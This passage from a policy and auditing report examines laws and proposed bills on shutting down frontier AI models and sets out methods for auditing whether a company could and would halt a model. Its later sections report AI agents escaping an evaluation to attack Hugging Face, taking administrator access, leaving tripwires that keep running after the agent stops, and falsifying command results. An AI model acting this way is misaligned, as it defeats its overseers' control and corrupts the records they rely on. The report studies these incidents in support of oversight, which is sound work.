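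Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. One likely reason is that the Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face. Restriction, withdrawal and recall also concern a model's availability to customers. The Commission could have Kestrel withdrawn from the European market, but it probably could not use this clause to stop Kestrel's maker from training the model or using it internally.

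### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, decides before a release whether its safeguards are adequate, manages risks from internal use, and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

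SB 53 does not require companies to be able to shut a model down, and it does not require them to stop anything in response to an incident. A company could write that it will investigate incidents and take appropriate action, much as OpenAI does in its governance framework, and then comply by doing that.

The law makes a firm promise more valuable. If Kestrel's maker promised in its framework to withdraw any model whose safeguards had failed, and then did not, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That is a small sum for a company like OpenAI, which earned about that much every 13 minutes in August 2026, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could do more harm by reducing trust in it.

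This also gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises, because writing "will withdraw" creates a legal risk that writing "may withdraw" does not. Companies can rewrite an inconvenient rule as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore holds companies to what they have written but does not ensure that they write a halting condition.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required much more. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative under their control. This would have covered internal use, but not copies of open weights that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to describe in detail the conditions for a full shutdown. The bill would have barred them from using a model commercially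 or offering it to the public if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have applied to a model already in service.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused similar harm. This is a reasonable criticism of the bill's coverage, but hardly an argument against requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. It omits SB 1047's requirements that developers be able to shut down their models and describe when they would do so.

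New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 forbade companies to deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and the final text drops the ban. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The final Act does not require developers to be able to shut a model down or to specify when they would halt one.

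### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would bring back part of what California rejected. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others over a network, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

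If the revenue must come from that system, the bill has a serious gap. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025, and Anthropic would have had no duties for it until 2027 at the earliest. The phrase may instead mean revenue from all of a company's large models, which would be more sensible. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and could then clarify which revenue counts.

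The department would also have to issue rules requiring companies to be able to:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

Lieu's office adds slowing a system down to this list, but the bill only requires the department to consider that, along with disabling single functions and moving customers to an earlier version. The bill also doesn't define "shut down". Under SB 1047, a shutdown covered training and internal copies, but a company under this bill might argue that cutting off its customers was enough. The bill also doesn't say how quickly a shutdown must take effect. The department might fill these gaps, but it would have to write the binding rules within 90 days, three months before its voluntary technical standards were due.

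### When could the government order a shutdown?

The homeland security secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
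- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- A loss of control occurs, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is broad. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a fault and it deletes the failing test instead, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. An order must be proportionate, so the secretary could not reasonably shut down a whole model over one deleted test. But companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days, and there could be thousands under this definition.

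The bill is too narrow on misuse. If Kestrel gives a terrorist real help with a biological weapon, the secretary would probably have to wait for 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, because Kestrel has not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or chosen its own goal. By the earlier calculation, a company should often act when a danger is only about 1% likely. The bill does require companies to maintain the ability to take measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, but the secretary can issue an order only after an incident has happened.

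Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the suspension of Fable 5, but it is doubtful that either event would have allowed an order under the bill. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and Anadolu Agency points out that the Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation. One could argue that the test stopped being controlled once the agents escaped, but a company would certainly contest that. The Fable 5 case involved a way to bypass the model's safeguards, with no reported deaths or large losses.

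A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check, inspecting its premises if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill does not say what a company that had fixed the problem would have to show to restart the system, or when the order would end.

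Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an order up to $20 million a day. The higher figure is less than a fifth of the roughly $110 million a day that OpenAI was earning in August. A company might therefore lose less by paying the fine than by switching off its most profitable models, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

The bill would require companies to be able to stop their systems and would let the government order them to do so, but it would not require a company to stop anything before it received such an order.

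A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would allow earlier intervention than the AI Kill Switch Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would also override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping any state laws that are more protective.

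| Law or code | Status in early December 2026 | Halting condition | Who could force a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 4.2 | Voluntary, with most leading developers signed up | Yes, judged by the company's own criteria | Nobody under the Code itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force since 2 August, apparently unused | None | European Commission, for the EU market |
| California SB 53 | In force | None; the company must follow what it wrote | Nobody directly; the state can seek penalties |
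| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None; the company must follow what it wrote | Nobody directly; the state can seek penalties |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, and a duty to write detailed conditions for a shutdown | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | None | Homeland security secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | None reported | Commerce secretary, for development |

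### Would a federal kill switch do more good than harm?

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue mainly that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The state laws indeed contain no such guarantee. In September, an automatic stop at OpenAI failed, which shows that a company can wrongly believe it has this ability. A duty to maintain it would require little extra work from most leading companies, since they have already built much of what they would need.

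Critics worry more about the power to issue orders. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, calls a mandatory kill switch over an information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it. A government could, for example, use a minor incident as a pretext to shut down a model whose answers it disliked. The broad definition of loss of control makes this easier, and a company could be offline for a week before the secretary had to answer its appeal.

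However, the government can already shut models down. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the Fable 5 episode revealed enormous federal power over advanced AI, with no coherent standard for using it. The bill would improve on this by listing triggers, requiring orders to be proportionate and requiring a report to Congress after each one. But it would leave the export-control power unchanged, so an official who could not meet the bill's conditions could still use that power instead. Congress would have to limit the export-control power as well to get the bill's full benefit.

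In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that proposals for kill switches leave unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who gives the order. The objection is largely right on the other two points, because the bill does not define a shutdown and its triggers include both trivial faults and catastrophes.

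Thierer also doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. That doubt is convincing because the secretary must first learn of an incident, consult two other officials and make a formal determination, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only days. In such a fast emergency, the company's own ability to stop its model would matter far more. An order would be more useful against a company that refused to withdraw a model after a known incident.

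Thierer's concern about competition with China is weaker against this bill. He argues that American rules do not govern Chinese systems and could put American developers at a disadvantage. Frequent shutdown orders could do that, but keeping a working switch would not slow a company down much. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, opposes a pause in AI development because of competition with China but supports requiring a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

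The bill had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

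Thierer's last objection is that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop there "as opposed to competing on safety", leaving the public with a false sense of how safe the systems are. Companies do not compete much on this point now, given how few of their frameworks contain a clear rule for withdrawing a model, so a minimum would probably raise the general standard. But a company could pass every inspection of its shutdown switch without having decided when to use it. Congress could reduce this risk by also requiring companies to publish the conditions for a shutdown, as SB 1047 would have done.

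## How can an outside reader show that a framework lacks a halting condition?

No AI safety law now in force requires a company to write down when it would withdraw a model, so anyone who wants to know has to read the company's own framework. A reader can show that a framework contains a halting condition with a single quotation, but showing that it lacks one is harder, because the reader may have overlooked a document or searched for the wrong word. Several organisations have graded the frameworks, and their grades are a useful start, but they mostly measure something broader than whether a halting condition exists.

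### How SaferAI scored halting

In the study cited earlier, SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%.

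One criterion, number 2.2.4, concerns halting. SaferAI looks for three things:

- a commitment to pause development, deployment or both if the company cannot show that its safeguards meet the required standard, until they do
- a process for pausing development before the risk becomes unacceptable, or a credible plan to create one
- a process for withdrawing a deployed model.

| SaferAI's score | Companies | Halting conditions in METR's comparison |
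|---|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Deployment and development |
| 50% | xAI | Deployment |
| 25% | Microsoft, G42 | Deployment and development |
| 25% | Amazon | Deployment |
| 25% | NVIDIA, Magic | Development |
| 10% | Google DeepMind | Deployment and development |
| 10% | Naver | Deployment |
| 0% | Cohere | Neither |

Nobody scored above 50%, so even the imaginary best-practice company would get only half marks for halting.

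SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% based on version 2.2 of its policy, crediting the rules on interim measures, pausing training and withdrawing a model. It withheld the other half because Anthropic had not defined the interim measures in advance or set the level of risk at which development must stop. SaferAI also wanted conditions and processes for withdrawal. The criticism about conditions seems a little harsh, since the policy did give one (that no interim measure was adequate), but the criticism about processes seems fair.

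SaferAI gave Amazon 25% because the company commits only to holding back a release, not to pausing development. SaferAI also marked Amazon down for leaving internal use unclear.

These scores are a poor guide to what would happen to existing users, because the criterion combines development with deployment. OpenAI and xAI scored as well as Anthropic, although OpenAI's framework did not explicitly require it to withdraw anything and xAI's shutdown clause was optional.

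The criterion also has little effect on a company's overall score. It makes up 20% of a subsection, which makes up 65% of a group, which makes up 25% of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325, or about 3%

Anthropic dropped its rules on pausing and withdrawal after SaferAI had finished its assessment. If Anthropic's score on this criterion fell from 50% to zero as a result, its overall score would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, so a reader comparing the totals would hardly notice that the rules were gone.

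Scores also vary between editions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) listed scores from 10% to 90% for five companies on the same criterion. In SaferAI's later study, the top score was 50%. Some companies had revised their frameworks by then, which may explain the drop, but the graders may also have become stricter. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree about a score. It published its reasons and the passages it relied on, so readers can check each judgement.

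### Why METR and SaferAI seem to disagree

The clearest disagreement in the table is over Google DeepMind. METR lists it as having conditions for halting both deployment and development, while SaferAI gives it 10%, the score for a topic that a company barely acknowledges.

METR notes whether a framework has a passage on the subject, while SaferAI assesses how much the passage commits the company to, giving less credit for "may consider" than for "will". SaferAI thinks Google DeepMind relies heavily on discretionary phrases. Both results can therefore be right, since a framework can have a passage on the subject and still score 10%.

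### What broader grades leave out

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts shared the grading. Each weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, it adopted SaferAI's indicators but left the scoring to its own experts:

| Company | Grade for safety frameworks |
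|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

Anthropic ranked first even though one reviewer thought its retreat from pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, yet they ranked only one step below xAI because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams. A grade this broad cannot show whether a particular clause exists. The reviewers' comments are more helpful. For example, the reviewers say it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

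*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. None of their 21 indicators is specifically about halting. A framework with no halting condition might lose marks for credibility (whether following the framework would keep risks acceptable), but only if the grader notices the gap. The rubric also has no sample commitments to compare a clause with, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

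The rubric does include a good test of transparency. Alaga and colleagues think a framework should be detailed enough for an outsider to implement independently. For a halting condition, this means someone with only the document should be able to tell when a model must go offline and what has to happen next.

### A checklist for a complete condition

To pass that test, a halting condition needs seven elements. The table shows them for Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier.

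| Element | What the text must settle | Example for Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has gone wrong? | A jailbreak gets Kestrel to give real help with a biological weapon |
| Evidence | How sure must the company be? | The jailbreak works in at least 3 of 100 attempts |
| Decider | Who orders the halt? | The safety officer on duty |
| Action | What stops, and for whom? | All customers lose access |
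| Deadline | How soon? | Within four hours |
| Restart condition | What must the company show before resuming? | Outside testers cannot reproduce the result, and a board committee agrees |
| Disclosure | Who finds out? | The public, within 14 days |

A company could write a complete halting condition in three or four sentences. Even well-known proposals leave out much of what such a condition needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all said they could support a coordinated pause in AI development, but the Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals do not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge.

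An auditor can then give the text one of five grades:

| Grade | What the text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Does not mention stopping the activity | None |
| Aspirational | States a goal but no stop | "We aim to keep Kestrel's risks acceptable" |
| Discretionary | Mentions a stop but leaves the company free not to make it | "We may suspend Kestrel" |
| Incomplete | Commits the company to a stop but lacks at least one element | "We will suspend Kestrel if its safeguards fail" |
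| Complete | Commits the company to a stop and has all seven elements | The Kestrel rule above |

The auditor should grade development, release, internal use and use by existing customers separately, because a framework may have a firm rule for one and no rule for another. Anthropic's old withdrawal rule would count as incomplete for existing customers, since its only deadline was to act "promptly". That rule was still far better than most, so "incomplete" covers a wide range, and the auditor should list the missing elements beside the grade.

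### Grading Microsoft and G42

Two clauses from the earlier survey show how the grades work. Microsoft promises that it "will pause development and deployment", and G42's rule is that a model's deployment "must be restricted".

| Element | Microsoft | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | The required level of safeguards is out of reach |
| Evidence | Not stated | The levels are described, but with no pass mark |
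| Decider | Not in the clause, though senior executives have authority over risks | Not in the clause |
| Action | Pause, perhaps only for new releases | Restriction, of unstated severity |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Restart condition | Mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk" | Reaching the required level, by implication |
| Disclosure | None in the clause | None in the clause |

Both clauses use binding verbs, so neither is discretionary. Microsoft's clause is incomplete for development and release. It is also incomplete for existing customers if "deployment" is read broadly, but if the term is read narrowly, the framework may not cover them at all.

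When a framework's wording is ambiguous, an auditor can choose the reading that makes their claim harder to prove. They should use the most generous reasonable reading before claiming that a company lacks a halting condition, and the strictest before claiming that it has one. Microsoft's clause doesn't clearly support either claim about existing customers, so the fair finding is that the company's position is unclear.

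G42's clause is incomplete for existing customers and does not require withdrawal. It covers only products that G42 deploys externally, so on this clause alone the framework would be graded silent on internal use. But in a separate passage on incidents, G42 writes that its response "might involve" immediately restricting access to a model externally, internally or both, which raises the grade for internal use to discretionary. An auditor who stopped at the section on safeguards would have wrongly reported that the framework does not address internal use.

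### Searching for something that may not exist

The reliability of a claim that something is missing depends on how thorough the search was, so the auditor should list every document they read, with its version and date. The Future of Life Institute did this in its evidence tables for winter 2025, recording, for example, that it had used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 22 September 2025. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud it wrote "No safety framework publicly found", which leaves open the possibility that an unpublished framework exists.

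The list of documents matters because a company may have more than one framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI assessed only the policy, which it considered more comprehensive. That is sensible for scoring, but a reader can't conclude from the policy alone that Anthropic has never published a particular commitment. The list should also include blog posts and research papers, although a practice they describe may have been a one-off experiment rather than a lasting commitment.

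Companies also use different words for similar actions. Anthropic wrote "de-deploy", xAI "shut down", Microsoft "pause" and G42 "restricted", so a search for "halt" would miss all four clauses. The auditor should also try:

- suspend, cease, discontinue
- withdraw, recall, remove, retire
- roll back, revert, replace
- disable, limit, revoke, contain
- terminate, deactivate, take offline.

No list of search terms will catch every relevant passage. Google DeepMind's rule that releases "take place only after" approval, for example, contains none of these terms. The passage could also be under almost any heading. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks has a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and a halting condition could reasonably go there instead of under deployment or incidents. The best safeguard is to read each framework in full, which is not much work. SaferAI's twelve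 frameworks came to a little over 100 pages, or about nine pages each.

### Using two coders

Two people can read the same clause and disagree about what it requires. At SaferAI, one researcher scored each criterion and two others then reviewed the scores. This catches mistakes, but it doesn't show how often researchers working separately would have agreed. Measuring that requires two researchers to score every framework without seeing each other's answers.

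Some of their agreement will be luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. Suppose both coders decide, for each of twelve frameworks, whether the text commits the company to restricting or withdrawing a model that customers already use. Each says yes to six frameworks and no to six:

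| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 5 | 1 |
| Coder A: no | 1 | 5 |

They agree on 10 of 12, or 83%. Two people who each said yes to half the frameworks at random would agree 50% of the time. So:

kappa = (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.67

This is fairly good agreement, but twelve frameworks is a small number. If the coders disagreed on four frameworks instead of two, and each still said yes to six, kappa would drop to 0.33.

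An even split is also unlikely, since few frameworks have a firm rule about existing customers. If each coder instead finds just one such rule, but in different frameworks, they still agree on 10 of 12, or 83%. Chance agreement is now about 85%, because both coders answer no for nearly every framework, so kappa is −0.09. The low kappa is right, because the coders never agree that a framework contains the rule. An auditor who reported only the 83% agreement would hide this.

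The coders should therefore publish their original answers and the passages they disputed. They can then try to settle their differences. Alaga and colleagues suggest a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, see anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them and revise their grades, but warn that people may defer to leading experts instead of the best arguments. This is another reason to calculate kappa before the discussion. A high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right, since both may have overlooked the same clause.

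### Asking the company and checking old versions

Before publishing, the auditor should send the company its draft grade and a narrow question, such as "Which published provision would require you to withdraw Kestrel if its safeguards failed, and how soon?" A company that knows of an overlooked clause has good reason to point it out. If the company replies only that it would withdraw a dangerous model, the auditor should record this as a statement of intent, because the reply does not identify a provision.

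Many companies will not reply. The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to nine companies on 20 April 2026, and only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned it. A failure to reply is weak evidence that a clause is missing, since the company may simply ignore such requests, but the auditor should still report the lack of a reply.

Earlier versions of a framework can provide stronger evidence, because a company that deleted a halting condition is unlikely to have left it out by oversight. The auditor should record the old wording, the date it disappeared and any reason the company gave. Anthropic's withdrawal rule is the clearest example of such a deletion. The institute's reviewers also concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided pause commitments from earlier versions of its framework.

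Old versions can also show that a company has lowered a standard, which weakens a halting condition much as the competitor exceptions do. SaferAI reports that Anthropic made its ASL-3 security standard more lenient shortly before releasing the first model that had to meet it. The same study notes that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released that July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds for that reason, but someone who read only the final version would not know they had been removed.

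### Could vague wording be prudent?

A company may have good reasons for leaving a halting condition open. In its rewritten policy, Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast to give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, whatever form the evidence takes. A fixed test score could soon become meaningless, and then force an unnecessary halt or fail to trigger a necessary one.

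This is a persuasive reason for flexibility about the trigger and the evidence, but a much weaker one for flexibility about the other elements. A company can decide who can order a halt, how quickly it must happen, who approves the restart and when to tell the public without predicting future tests. Anthropic could even keep its own approach and commit in writing to withdraw a deployed model within a stated time if it can no longer make a strong argument that the model is safe.

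Firm promises carry legal risk, which is another reason for caution. SaferAI accepts this but replies that legal risk is part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide. It also accepts that outside audits could make up for loose public wording if the auditors checked what the company did. A grade of "discretionary" therefore describes the text and is not necessarily a criticism of the company. Outsiders cannot predict from the wording what the company would do, even if the company chose it carefully.

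### Silence and private plans

A company that publishes nothing about withdrawing models may still have an internal plan, as OpenAI does for incidents. SaferAI acknowledges that a company with good private practices can score worse than one with weaker practices and clearer documents. A company can also fail to keep a commitment it has published. SaferAI points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on the model's tests and safeguards), despite having committed to share its evaluation results.

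The auditor should therefore write that a published framework contains no halting condition, and never that the company has no plan. The narrower claim still matters. A hospital that uses Kestrel cannot prepare for a withdrawal under rules it has never seen, and California can hold a company only to the framework it has published. For Kestrel's maker, a well-supported finding might read:

"We read versions 1 and 2 of the company's safety framework (version 2 is dated 3 March) and four related documents. Two coders working separately found no provision in version 2 or the related documents requiring the company to restrict or withdraw a model already in public use. Version 1 contained such a provision, and the company gave no reason for removing it. We asked the company on 1 June whether we had missed anything and had received no answer by 1 July. The company may have internal procedures that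 we have not seen."

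## How can an auditor test whether a company could and would stop?

A company can have a complete halting condition on paper but no working way to carry it out, or a working switch that nobody would dare to use. An auditor has to investigate these problems separately because they need different evidence. A drill can show whether the company is able to stop Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier. It is harder to establish whether the company would stop Kestrel when doing so is expensive, and the best evidence is usually how the company has behaved before.

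### What a mock recall measures

Makers of food and medical devices face a similar problem: they must be able to recall a product from many customers but seldom need to. They practise with mock recalls, often once a year. Staff or an auditor choose a batch, and the company tries to trace every unit, commonly within a four-hour limit. It records how long the tracing took, how much of the batch it could account for, how many customers it could reach, and which faults it must fix.

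Suppose a factory made 10,000 jars of sauce and can locate 9,600 in shops and 350 in its warehouse. It has accounted for 99.5% of the batch and must explain the other 50 jars, which may have broken or may be on sale without a record.

An AI company can refuse requests centrally, whereas the sauce maker has to ask shops to clear their shelves. The company can also switch off a test service and restore it within the hour, so it can rehearse the removal as well as the tracing. But the number of copies of a popular model is harder to track than the number of jars, because the software that runs the model starts new copies whenever demand rises.

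### Auditing the ability to stop

To start the audit, the company lists every running copy of Kestrel, including those in internal tools, test systems and customised versions, and every reseller that hosts the model. The auditor then checks the list against records the company keeps for other reasons, such as computing bills, and traces a random sample of requests back to listed copies.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used a check of this kind to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. If an auditor sampled 100 of Kestrel's requests and traced each one to a listed copy, they could be 95% confident that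 unlisted copies handled less than 3% of requests. The sample could still miss a copy that hardly anyone used, so the auditor also needs the computing bills.

Next, the auditor reads the internal instructions for a halt and asks a duty engineer who has never rehearsed them to walk through each step. This quickly exposes problems such as a listed contact who has left the company, or a step that depends on a chat tool that might be down.

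For every shift, the auditor also compares the list of people who are supposed to be able to stop Kestrel with the accounts that have permission to do so. A stop that needs a second person's approval may fail at 2 a.m. on a Sunday if nobody is available to give it. The auditor should also check who can restart the model and whether any AI agent could change these permissions. This is a realistic concern because, during the Hugging Face attack, agents gained administrator access to the internal software store that they were using as a message board.

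A timed drill comes next. The company can run it on a shadow service, a copy of Kestrel that receives duplicates of real requests but whose answers nobody sees. This gives a realistic load without disrupting customers. A live drill on perhaps 1% of customers would also test things that a shadow service lacks, such as the cooperation of resellers. Either way, the auditor plants a convincing alert at a time that the duty staff do not know in advance, and measures what happens:

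| In a mock recall | In a drill on Kestrel | Imaginary result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to trace the batch | Time from the alert to the last output | 74 minutes (20 to notice, 50 to decide, 4 to cut off) |
| Share of the batch accounted for | Share of running copies stopped | 1,188 of 1,200, or 99% |
| Share of customers reached | Resellers that confirmed the stop | 3 of 4 |
| Faults to fix | Faults to fix | One reseller had an old telephone number |

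Kestrel's maker could save most of an hour here with a clearer rule about who decides, but at most four minutes with a faster switch. OpenAI's slow stop in September was also a delay in deciding, which an auditor who timed only the switch would have missed. The 12 copies still running matter despite the 99% figure, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one copy.

Passing a single drill shows little. Even if the company passed 10 drills out of 10, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 300 passes in a row, the upper limit falls to 1%. Waking the duty staff for 300 drills a year is impractical, but the company can test its automatic stop on the shadow service every day and run the full exercise only occasionally.

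The auditor should test the fallback separately. If Kestrel handles 10,000 requests a second at its peak and the older model can handle only 7,000, then 30% of peak requests will fail after the switch, and managers will soon be under pressure to bring Kestrel back. The auditor should also try the jailbreak on the older model, which may have the same weakness.

Finally, the auditor checks that nothing restarts by itself. Software for large services usually replaces a failed copy automatically, and may treat a deliberate stop as a failure. The auditor can reboot some machines, wait a day or two and repeat the inventory.

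Auditors should also look for programs that the model left behind. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents set up tripwires that sent information to other agents after the agent that created them had stopped running. Some also falsified the recorded results of their commands. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although the cases they saw were small experiments. To confirm a stop, auditors should therefore use data the model cannot alter, such as independent measurements of network traffic or chip activity.

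### Evidence of willingness

To judge whether a company would stop, an auditor should look at decisions it has already made under pressure. A real withdrawal could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas stopping in a drill costs almost nothing and everyone involved will probably be praised for it.

The best place to start is the record of alerts and near misses. After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged companies to log AI misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases more deeply, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To help an auditor judge whether a company would stop, the log should include occasions when staff considered a halt and decided against it. A few weeks before the attack, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let an evaluation continue. An auditor would want to know what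 they had seen, which rule they applied and whether anyone later reviewed their decision. The auditor should also sample the raw alerts, because a list of incidents contains only what somebody chose to record.

An auditor can also learn from recommendations that were overruled. Suppose that Kestrel's safety advisers recommended restricting a model six times in two years, and the chief executive agreed five times. If the sixth case was the only one that involved the company's main product, the five agreements don't show that the company would restrict that product. Advisers may also stop recommending what they expect the chief executive to refuse, so the auditor should compare early drafts with the final advice. Some companies already keep useful records. Anthropic, for example, must document every staff report of a possible breach of its policy and update its board each quarter on all of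 them, including those it could not substantiate.

Pay and promotion show what a company rewards. If managers earn bonuses for launching on time, and the last engineer who halted a model was moved to a worse job, duty staff will conclude that halting a model could hurt their careers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a culture that prioritises growth and rapid development over safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonus rules, promotion records and internal messages could support or undermine that allegation.

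The auditor should then interview the people who have the power to stop a system, one at a time and without their managers. It helps to ask everyone what they would do in the same case, for example if Kestrel had given real help with a pathogen in 3 of 100 attempts and no executive was answering the telephone. If five duty engineers give five different answers, the company has no shared rule, whatever its documents contain. The auditor should also ask each person about the last time they considered stopping something, since people are better at reporting what they did than at predicting what they would do.

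Interviews are most useful alongside documents written before anyone expected an audit. METR had both for its review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report, along with written answers to its questions.

### What if the company has never halted anything?

A company that has never halted a deployed system may not have needed to, or may have ignored every reason to do so. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how many occasions called for a halt.

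Suppose a willing company would stop on 80% of such occasions and a reluctant company on only 10%. The auditor initially thinks that Kestrel's maker is equally likely to be either. If there was one occasion and the company did not stop, the probability that it is willing becomes:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%

| Occasions that called for a halt | Probability that a company with no halts is willing |
|---|---|
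| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 1% |

The absence of halts is strong evidence against a company if there were three occasions that called for one, but it is not evidence if there were none. The percentages are invented, and real occasions are not independent, but the calculation shows why an auditor should count the occasions before interpreting the lack of halts. The company should not do the counting, because a reluctant company will tend to decide that no halt was needed.

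Poor monitoring can also make the count look like zero. The auditor can check this by planting test cases. If the company's monitors catch only 2 of 20, a lack of alerts is little evidence that the true count is zero.

An auditor should also examine what past halts show. OpenAI's halts in 2026 are good evidence that it will interrupt its own research, but weaker evidence that it would cut off paying customers. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 under a government order, so the suspension provides little evidence of what the company would do without one.

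### What METR could establish about the Hugging Face attack

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the most detailed public example of outsiders examining such an incident from inside the company. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

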